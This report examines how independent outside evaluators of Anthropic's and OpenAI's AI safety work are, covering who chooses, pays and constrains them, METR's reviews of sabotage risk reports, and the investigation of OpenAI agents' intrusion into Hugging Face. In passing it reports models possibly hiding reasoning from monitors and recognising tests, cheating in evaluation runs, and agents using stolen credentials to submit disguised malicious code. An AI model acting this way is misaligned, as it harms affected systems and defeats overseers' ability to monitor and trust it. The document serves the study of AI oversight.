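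Deeper access came with tighter limits on publication. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researchers saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redacted material. Both organisations said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

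OpenAI also issued general advice to evaluators in May, in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The advice covers how to run a valid test but not who should choose or pay the tester. OpenAI asks evaluators to report which claim they tested, what tools and budget the model had, and how they checked that the model wasn't cheating or underperforming on purpose. A second evaluator with the same access could use such a report to repeat the test as a back-check.

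The playbook also reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the budget in a test of hacking skills from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59 per cent. An honest evaluator with the smaller budget would have judged the model less dangerous. OpenAI pays some testers in credits for using its models, so it could influence a result by limiting those credits, without changing the report. In its favour, the playbook urges evaluators to draw out a model's strongest performance, which would tend to make the findings more alarming.

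### Anthropic's tests for a reviewer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets out what makes a reviewer acceptable, which OpenAI's 2025 post does not do. Under version 3.4, in force since July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months with some sensitive passages removed. It may also give outside reviewers a fuller version and ask them to comment publicly.

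Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous AI behaviour work and how they can mislead, such as when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They should also have incentives to be candid. For example, a review team's income, standing and success should not depend "entirely" on being invited back by Anthropic and "similar companies". The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives or partners of anyone at Anthropic, or live with them.

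The inclusion of "similar companies" matters because a reviewer's other clients give her a reason to be honest only if they value candour. But read literally, the word "entirely" would let an organisation pass even if it got 90 per cent of its revenue from AI companies.

The personal test also has a gap, since it excludes a reviewer married to an Anthropic employee but not an employee's former colleague, co-author or friend of ten years. The Swiss National Science Foundation's screening was stricter, yet the reviewers applicants nominated were still lenient. None of Anthropic's tests covers what a reviewer already believes. A sincere expert who has long agreed with the company's approach could pass them all, so they do little to reduce the selection effect.

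Letting an outside body reject reviewers could help with that, though less than letting it choose them. According to Anthropic (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve each reviewer since April 2026. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. In the earlier scoring model, a group that invites the most lenient of five candidates gets a bad agenda passed about 55 per cent of the time. If the trust could identify and reject the most lenient candidate, and the group then proposed the next most lenient, the figure would fall to about 33 per cent. Choosing among the five at random would lower it to 24 per cent.

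The trust's power also depends on the company's board, which can change the policy after merely consulting the trust.

#### When Anthropic must commission a review

Anthropic has to complete a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that a reasonable outside researcher couldn't judge whether she agreed with its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it helps to double the pace of AI progress.

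The second condition has some independent protection. The chief executive, the board, the trust or the executive responsible for the policy can each declare a report significantly redacted, and at least 200 employees see the full text and could object if the public version hides too much. But Anthropic decides whether a model counts as highly capable. A heavily redacted report on a model just below that threshold would need no review unless the trust asked for one, and that review could be private.

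Anthropic has a reasonable case for linking review to redaction, because outsiders can criticise a complete report without an invitation. It also says it wants external review to become its normal practice, and it has commissioned reviews that these conditions did not require.

The timing weakens the review. Anthropic's chief executive and responsible executive approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the trust. Reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their criticism may arrive after the decision it concerns. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and that it may later require this.

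The policy is strongest on publication. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic also asks them to say whether a hidden passage matters to any of their disagreements with the report. This deals with the problem in the PwC case, where readers of the final report couldn't tell that something important was missing.

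Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. The check doesn't cover whether the company's judgements about risk were right.

### Three levels of access at Anthropic

In October Anthropic announced a separate three-level system for evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the rights at each level. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to make redactions, but they may dispute these publicly. Evaluators at the highest level have similar publication rights and work much as employees do.

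METR is the only organisation at the highest level. Six of its staff have desks at Anthropic, company laptops and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices.

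METR negotiated these terms from a strong position. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. METR had published its own demands the day before the announcement, including private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions. It also didn't need Anthropic's money, and a newer or poorer organisation might have accepted much weaker terms.

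SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the lower level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and it knows that after Anthropic reads the review, the company will consider moving it to a higher level, with more access and more freedom to publish.

That is access dependence, though a company sensibly wants to see whether an outside organisation can keep secrets before handing them over. Anthropic could reduce the pressure by asking someone who hasn't read the verdict, such as its security staff, to decide whether SecureBio handled the material safely. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could then decide on the promotion.

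According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. METR works at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners. If the New York Fed's supervisors deferred to banks anyway, an invited evaluator has at least as much reason to defer to the company it reviews.

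METR can publish, which gives it one advantage over those supervisors. Beim's criticism of the New York Fed stayed secret for about two years. If METR's staff grew too friendly with their hosts, outsiders could at least look for signs of it across METR's reports.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for the first phase of its own programme. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. The main audience for Goodfire's work is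 OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests independence, but OpenAI's interest also showed Goodfire how much it might be worth to stay on good terms with the company it reviews.

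Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the best documented. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI limits their access to agreed models, periods and questions. It can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it promised not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

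That promise is hard to enforce because an embarrassing document about how OpenAI trains its models will usually also contain intellectual property. Apollo would need to see the document to know which reason applied.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The selection effect therefore extends to witnesses, since OpenAI picks them as well as the reviewer. Apollo most needs to meet employees who think a safety test is worthless, but those OpenAI hasn't chosen would have to reveal themselves to the company before they could explain their concerns.

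Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that such employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also pointed out that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

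In return, Apollo won the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, including how redactions affect its conclusions. It calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms them. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

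This is a clear improvement on the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood couldn't disclose redactions. Readers who learn that OpenAI refused to confirm a point can treat the refusal as a warning. But as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) points out, readers who can't see the evidence behind a conclusion of Apollo's still have to trust it.

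#### How the agreements compare with Altman's pledge

Most of those who have commented think OpenAI's terms fall short of the "employee-like access" it pledged. Transluce said its pilot did not offer such access. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners but thinks it has retreated from the pledge. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI had dismissed him, so he may have a grievance, but his description fits the published terms.

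Apollo joined the disagreement in early December, when Alex Meinke, its head of research, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the evaluators' access. Chen said they had access to the company's largest training run, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and could ask for more.

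Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither of them identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Outsiders therefore can't tell who is right. Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would be an honest result, but OpenAI could keep saying that nobody had found anything wrong.

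### The terms side by side

The table compares five arrangements for which at least some terms are public.

| | Anthropic: reviewers of Risk Reports | Anthropic: METR | Anthropic: Accenture | OpenAI: outside testers, 2025 terms | OpenAI: Apollo, 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who else must approve | Long-Term Benefit Trust | not given | not given | not given | not given |
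| Who pays | not given | METR | Anthropic | OpenAI, unless the tester declines | not given |
| What the reviewer sees | The report, less what the law requires Anthropic to withhold or what would endanger its legal rights | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Access "comparable to an employee's", with details still open in September | Early versions of models, and more if OpenAI agrees that a test needs it | Agreed models, periods and questions |
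| Who can block publication | Nobody, apart from confidential details | Nobody, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | not given, but rights are more limited than METR's | OpenAI | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not for being unfavourable |
| How long it lasts | 30 days per report | not given | not given | not given | Four months |

The company chooses the reviewer in all five cases, but what the reviewer can say afterwards varies widely. One tester needs written permission to speak, while METR can publish a finding Anthropic dislikes.

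It is harder to find out who can end an arrangement early. OpenAI's contract excerpts contain no clause on this, and neither does the part of Anthropic's policy on external review. A company can cut off an evaluator who works in its offices on its laptops within an afternoon. If this happened to METR, it would keep its right to publish but would have nothing new to report.

A fixed term helps only if it is the reviewer's last, as it was for the Chinese audit partners. Apollo's pilot ends after four months, but OpenAI has called it a first phase with more embedded work to follow, so Apollo will write its reports while hoping for a second phase.

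### Who pays, and what the reviewer can lose

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is the clearest case in which the reviewed party pays. In September, six days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test its models from the inside. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's work directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*).

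Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. In December 2025 Accenture announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with about 30,000 staff to be trained on Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to use Anthropic's programming tool, and the companies planned to sell products together to banks, hospitals and governments. Accenture therefore earns more when its clients trust Claude, regardless of what it charges for evaluation, and a report that Claude was unsafe would damage something it sells.

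On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's founders, published a letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business.

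Accenture would easily pass Anthropic's own test of dependence, because a firm of that size doesn't depend "entirely" on AI companies. The policy's ban on a financial interest in Anthropic might cover a joint business group, but the policy doesn't define "financial interest". These tests apply to reviewers of Risk Reports, and Accenture didn't agree to review those.

There are some reasons to trust Accenture as an outside reviewer. It has a reputation to protect across thousands of clients, which DeAngelo thought made large firms more independent. Its arrangement with Anthropic isn't exclusive, and Anthropic expects it to evaluate other developers too, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Large consulting fees also did not seem to stop auditors from issuing going-concern warnings.

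But those warnings were public. In October, Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited publication rights. So the evaluator Anthropic pays had less freedom to publish than METR, which covers its own costs.

#### Why a flat fee is not enough

OpenAI promises that testers' pay does not depend on the result, and the researchers' letter asks for the same rule. Brundage and colleagues support the rule but consider it insufficient, because an assessor may still hope to be invited back.

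The earlier example of a returning reviewer shows why. Her fee for each round was fixed in advance, but candour still cost her an expected 1.2 because it put her future rounds at risk. A rule against contingent fees would have changed nothing, since her fees were not contingent.

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, which goes further than the rule. Suppose that half the value of the returning reviewer's future rounds came from fees and half from what access does for her research and reputation. Refusing all fees would only halve her expected loss from candour, to 0.6. For an organisation whose whole purpose is to study the newest models, access could account for much more than half the value. Critics have also questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's staff and investors, which are separate from fees.

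Donors, the AI industry as a whole or governments could pay evaluators instead of the company under review. Donors pay for METR's work, which lets it refuse terms it dislikes, but few evaluators could raise enough from donors to work inside every large AI company. A pool funded by all the companies would stop any one of them from rewarding a favorable report, though evaluators might still go easy on the industry. Governments could pay from taxes or fees, as they do for many inspectors, but they would have their own interests. A government that wants its AI companies to win a race may not want to hear bad news about them.

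A pool wouldn't be enough if the company still chose the evaluator, and the Gujarat reform took both powers away from the plants.

### The companies' reasons for keeping control

AI companies give three main reasons for keeping these powers. One is security, because details of a model's weaknesses could help criminals or hostile states. OpenAI had staff accompany the METR and Redwood researchers on site, and their company devices never left the building.

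Most disputes over publication arise from trade secrets. Evaluators often work with several competing companies, and one who has seen how Anthropic designs a model might unintentionally pass that knowledge to OpenAI. Anthropic says this is why it withholds model architecture from METR, and that it will generally try to share such details, after an internal check, when a risk assessment needs them. It also keeps the METR team's material from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

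The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Details of how a company rewards a model during training are valuable to its rivals, but Apollo needs them to judge whether training encouraged the model to deceive.

The remaining reason is a shortage of qualified people. Anthropic's policy describes external review as an experiment, because there are no established organisations or procedures for it. Anthropic and OpenAI draw on the same few organisations. METR evaluates both companies, and SecureBio supplied a virology test for OpenAI's GPT-5 before it began reviewing Anthropic. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

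These reasons support some of the companies' powers much better than others. Security and trade secrets can justify controlled laptops, a sealed team and redactions. They don't justify forbidding a reviewer to reveal that a redaction exists, since Anthropic lets METR reveal this without apparent harm. They also don't require the company to make the final choice of reviewer. The company could object to candidates on security grounds, as governments do when they refuse a clearance, and let someone else choose among the rest, provided that it had to give reasons and could object to only a few. The limit matters because at PLOS ONE, the reviewers whom authors asked editors to exclude were much harsher than those the editors chose themselves.

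The shortage of expert evaluators helps protect the best-known ones. If a company dropped METR after a harsh report, people would notice, and few organisations of similar standing could replace it. Lesser-known evaluators lack that protection. They also can't become experts without access, which the companies control. By choosing who gets access, companies therefore help cause the shortage that justifies their choices.

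### Commitments beyond a single company

In its own policy, Anthropic acknowledges that companies are not the best judges of their reviewers. It recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough, perhaps through national regulation.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed in September 2026, falls well short of that. They promised internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, and have until the end of December to hire the auditor. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. OpenAI has said its four agreements support its commitments under the accord, but it chose all four assessors and agreed with them on the limits of their work.

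The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. If every competent evaluator insisted on these conditions, a company couldn't find one that would accept less. But that takes agreement among organisations that compete for the same few invitations, and a consulting firm outside the group could still accept weaker conditions.

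Requiring companies to hire an auditor but letting them choose which one is roughly what the Gujarat High Court did with polluting plants in 1996. The auditors often falsely reported that plants were complying, despite the court's safeguards.

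## What outside reviewers of AI safety work have said, and under what pressure

Nobody can check a verdict on the risk from an AI model by taking a second reading, the way the engineers in Gujarat did, so readers have to judge an outside review of an AI company by its arguments and the conditions the reviewer worked under. METR's reviews of Anthropic give readers a good deal of evidence for this, listing METR's objections, grading how serious each one is, and describing how Anthropic handled the drafts.

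### METR's three reviews of Anthropic

Two of the reviews concern sabotage, which Anthropic defines as harmful action that an AI model takes on its own and that contributes to a later catastrophe. A model that writes code for Anthropic could, for example, spoil safety research or poison the training data of its successor. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was very low for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers 16 of Anthropic's claims. METR agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two.

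METR's main objection was to the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic monitors that text for signs of bad intent. METR thought training could teach a model to act on simple bad motives without writing them down, and that a model might also recognise a safety test without mentioning it. These doubts made METR slightly less confident, but it still thought the risk was low, citing experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

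METR's access was most useful when METR questioned one of Anthropic's answers. It had sent the company a list of assumptions that its assessment relied on and asked it to confirm or deny each. Some concerned whether training had rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, which could teach it to make the reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic seems not to have known that its first answer was doubtful, so a reviewer who trusted that answer would have repeated the mistake.

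METR wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with the beliefs of employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic let it contact volunteers and other staff privately. By publication it had interviewed one person, who did not substantially contradict the company. If one in five employees had known something that contradicted the company's answers, a single interview would have had an 80% chance of missing that. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Of the details Anthropic withheld from the public, these estimates were among the few that mattered to METR's judgement.

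The second review, of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, was more critical. The first of two major objections in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is that Anthropic's tests for dangerous aims were not sensitive enough. Because the model might have recognised the tests, and because METR knew of minor misbehaviour the tests had missed, METR suspected they had missed more. In its own testing, METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

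METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five had first answered differently, three saying it was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic went back to them. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. If Anthropic asked only those five to reconsider, it would have missed any employees who had mistakenly underestimated the model.

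METR was "uncertain" about one of the report's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous aims from Anthropic's tests. It still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that the report's evidence did not adequately support this. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that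 the model had automated any important field.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models |
| Risk that Anthropic called very low | Sabotage | Sabotage | Catastrophe from automated research |
| METR's view of that conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, but because of other evidence |
| METR's view of the argument for it | Mostly adequate | Weak in several places | Inadequate |
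| Significant issues | 6 in an earlier draft, 3 at publication | 8, of which METR dropped 2 after Anthropic revised its report | not given |
| Anthropic's power over publication | Checked the text and changed nothing | Could veto the review; METR reworded one passage | not given |

### What three agreements are worth

METR disagreed with some of Anthropic's arguments but never overturned a conclusion. An independent reviewer might well have agreed with the conclusions three times too, because the models were probably too limited to cause a catastrophe.

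Suppose that each of Anthropic's conclusions had a 90 per cent chance of being right. An independent reviewer agrees with 95 per cent of right conclusions and 30 per cent of wrong ones, while a captured reviewer agrees with 95 per cent and 80 per cent. If the three cases are separate, the captured reviewer has about an 82 per cent chance of agreeing in all of them, and the independent one about 69 per cent. Someone who had thought capture as likely as independence should therefore raise their estimate of capture only from 50 to 54 per cent after three agreements. METR's agreement will be better evidence of whether it is captured once it reviews a model that could plausibly be dangerous.

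The reviewers' criticism is more informative than their agreement, because a reviewer anxious to please would have had reason to leave criticism out. METR became harsher from one review to the next, and in October 2026 Anthropic gave it wider access than it gave any other evaluator. METR doesn't seem to have lost access by criticising a company's arguments. Nobody knows what would happen if it rejected a conclusion, because it has not had occasion to do so in these reviews.

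The last two times METR agreed with Anthropic, it relied partly on what had happened since the model's release, which is a weakness. Weeks of safe use are good evidence that a model is safe, but Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model. A reviewer judging that decision would have had to set the evidence aside, and METR's own account suggests that in May it would probably have said the company had not decided well.

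### What Anthropic changed, and what METR dropped

Anthropic said it largely agreed with the 2025 criticism. It did not endorse every concern that METR and Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team had raised, and thought that more time and discussion would have settled some of them. METR had read a draft of the internal team's review early in its own work, so where the two agree, they don't count as independent opinions.

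Between drafts of a 2025 review, METR cut its list of objections from six significant issues and 17 minor ones to three significant and nine minor, a few of which were new. The number could have fallen because the company fixed its mistakes or because METR gave way to pressure. METR did not publish the earlier draft, so readers can't tell which objections it dropped or why.

Its next review was easier to check because METR (2026) published its assessments of both the February and March versions of Anthropic's report and listed every objection it had dropped between them. One was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main source of dangerous aims, when earlier stages of training might also produce them. Anyone can compare the two versions of the report and decide whether Anthropic answered this objection.

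METR also softened or withdrew some objections because of private messages from Anthropic. For example, it had complained that Anthropic gave too little information about whether its training rewarded models for seeking power. Anthropic then shared more results from an automated scan of its training tasks, and METR downgraded the objection from significant to minor. METR marked such cases clearly and said that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment that the extra information was good enough.

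Anthropic privately disclosed some information that counted against it, which a company trying to influence its reviewer would have had little reason to do. It told METR that a set of experiments testing whether the model could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

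### The Hugging Face investigation

The reviews of Anthropic dealt with the company's argument about its own models, but after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR had to establish facts about an event that had embarrassed OpenAI. According to The Decoder, OpenAI announced that METR would assess how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees investigated with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who was working under contract to METR. METR and Redwood published the same report, so it represents a single opinion.

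METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in detail. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in six days. Unlike a fee, METR could not spend this on salaries. But the investigators needed AI to analyse about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, in the time they had. OpenAI also raised their rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, which shows how a company that controls the tools as well as the evidence can help or hinder an investigation without changing the report.

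OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, including one it had asked them to add. The scope left out similar behaviour since May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. These are mostly the questions that would show whether OpenAI was at fault. The investigators could describe in detail what the agents did, but the scope kept them from saying much about why OpenAI had let it happen.

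Within that scope, OpenAI was forthcoming. It had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. They spoke with nine of its researchers, and OpenAI eventually gave them records that they believe cover more than 90 per cent of the relevant activity. They could not question the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had locked it away, and they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

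The investigators also had to delegate much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR said it could not rule out deliberate deception by the model. The selection effect therefore applied to the model the investigators relied on, since it came from the company under review.

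OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It limited the public report to 30 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report had more than 100, and they paraphrased some of the rest in the public one. They wrote at the top of the public report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

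### What evaluators and their critics say about pressure

METR wrote in a footnote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that it had worried that a harsh process would discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting and editing the report and negotiating redactions, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

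Evaluators seldom admit, under their own names, that they depend on companies for access. METR's reason was also public-spirited, since the world would probably be worse if no company ever invited investigators. This makes the pressure harder to resist than a threat to a fee, because a conscientious evaluator can feel that going easy on a company is the responsible thing to do. Refusing fees doesn't protect METR from this pressure.

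Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, described the same pressure in July. Companies give evaluators access voluntarily, he told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*), and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". He thought this led to short testing periods and limited access to models. Other testers told Axios they sometimes had days before a release where they used to have weeks. An evaluator who accepts three days to avoid seeming difficult may report honestly on what she found but miss what she would have found in three weeks.

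METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and answers the title's question with an unqualified no. Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that METR's staff would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic under accountants' independence rules, which also cover an accountant's superiors.

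Gyges adds a financial argument. METR takes free tokens, which are the companies' main product. The Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off, received money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR later received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but says this can't be proved.

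METR's donation rules address part of the objection. METR refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies or made at their direction, and lists a wide range of donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute. The rule on employees would not exclude a foundation whose backers own shares in Anthropic. But a donor with such an indirect tie to the company can't easily reward a particular review, and METR published its most critical review of Anthropic four months before Gyges wrote.

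Gyges' other two arguments are about power, and they hold even if every METR employee is impartial. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so METR could not keep track of most of what the company does. Anthropic can also remove METR whenever it likes. The publication rights METR won in October don't change either point.

The social ties are harder to assess. Friendship with a company's staff may make a reviewer more lenient, but it may also be how she learns that a safety test doesn't work. In Li's study of grants, related reviewers did slightly more good than harm, but they were outnumbered on their panels, while METR has usually reviewed Anthropic's arguments alone.

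### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on insiders who will talk to them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages with the outside researcher to disappear. The company dismissed all three a week later.

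Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Both thought the stated reason was a pretext, and Korbak believed he was actually fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

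OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described in their open letter. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. Financial Express printed OpenAI's full statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

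Outsiders cannot check either account, because OpenAI has not published its findings and the researchers say they received nothing in writing. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but many people use them for privacy. An innocent misunderstanding is also possible. The three had been warning colleagues about new model designs that might be harder to monitor. OpenAI's model designs are among its most valuable secrets, and anyone explaining the danger to an outsider would have to come close to revealing them.

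Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. Instead, in November OpenAI gave METR a part in its new programme. But the dismissals may affect what employees tell METR. The stock analysts Westphal and Clement studied grew more cautious after managers punished a colleague, and the researchers warned in their letter that their former colleagues were now afraid. An OpenAI employee who knows of a flaw in a safety test has to guess what she is allowed to tell an evaluator. She will probably guess cautiously whether or not OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because she doesn't know what the grounds were.

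### Reviews of the agenda itself

METR was judging whether particular models were dangerous, not whether a research agenda, such as Anthropic's plan for making far more capable models safe, would work. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI did assess a research agenda, and it is old enough that we can compare its conclusions with what happened next.

The funder's advisers were most doubtful about Agent Foundations if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning. Ten years later, deep learning has produced systems that write most of the code at some of the companies that build them. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it now thought this kind of research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that it would prioritize policy and public communication. Its Agent Foundations researchers left later that year.

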